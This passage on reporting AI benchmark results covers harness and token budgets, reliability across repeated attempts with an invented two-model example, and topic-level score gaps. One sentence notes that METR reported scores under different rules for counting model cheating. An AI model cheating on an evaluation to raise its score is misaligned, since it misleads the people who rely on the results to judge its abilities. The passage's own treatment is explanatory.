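A score also needs a description of the harness and the budget. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, tools and limits it uses for FrontierMath. A model may use up to a million tokens on a problem, and once it reaches 660,000 it has to submit an answer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness. When a score depends on how cheating is counted, evaluators can report the score under each rule, as METR did.

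Reliability matters too. The two invented models in the table below both score 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A always solves the same 60 tasks and never the others, while model B has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with one attempt | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) | 60% | Over 99.9% |
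| Tasks solved in all ten attempts | 60% | 0.6% |

Because the average doesn't distinguish the two models, someone assessing whether a model could ever do something dangerous needs the second row, and someone who depends on it every day needs the third.

An average can also hide differences between topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, in which a model scored 54% overall. Its scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.
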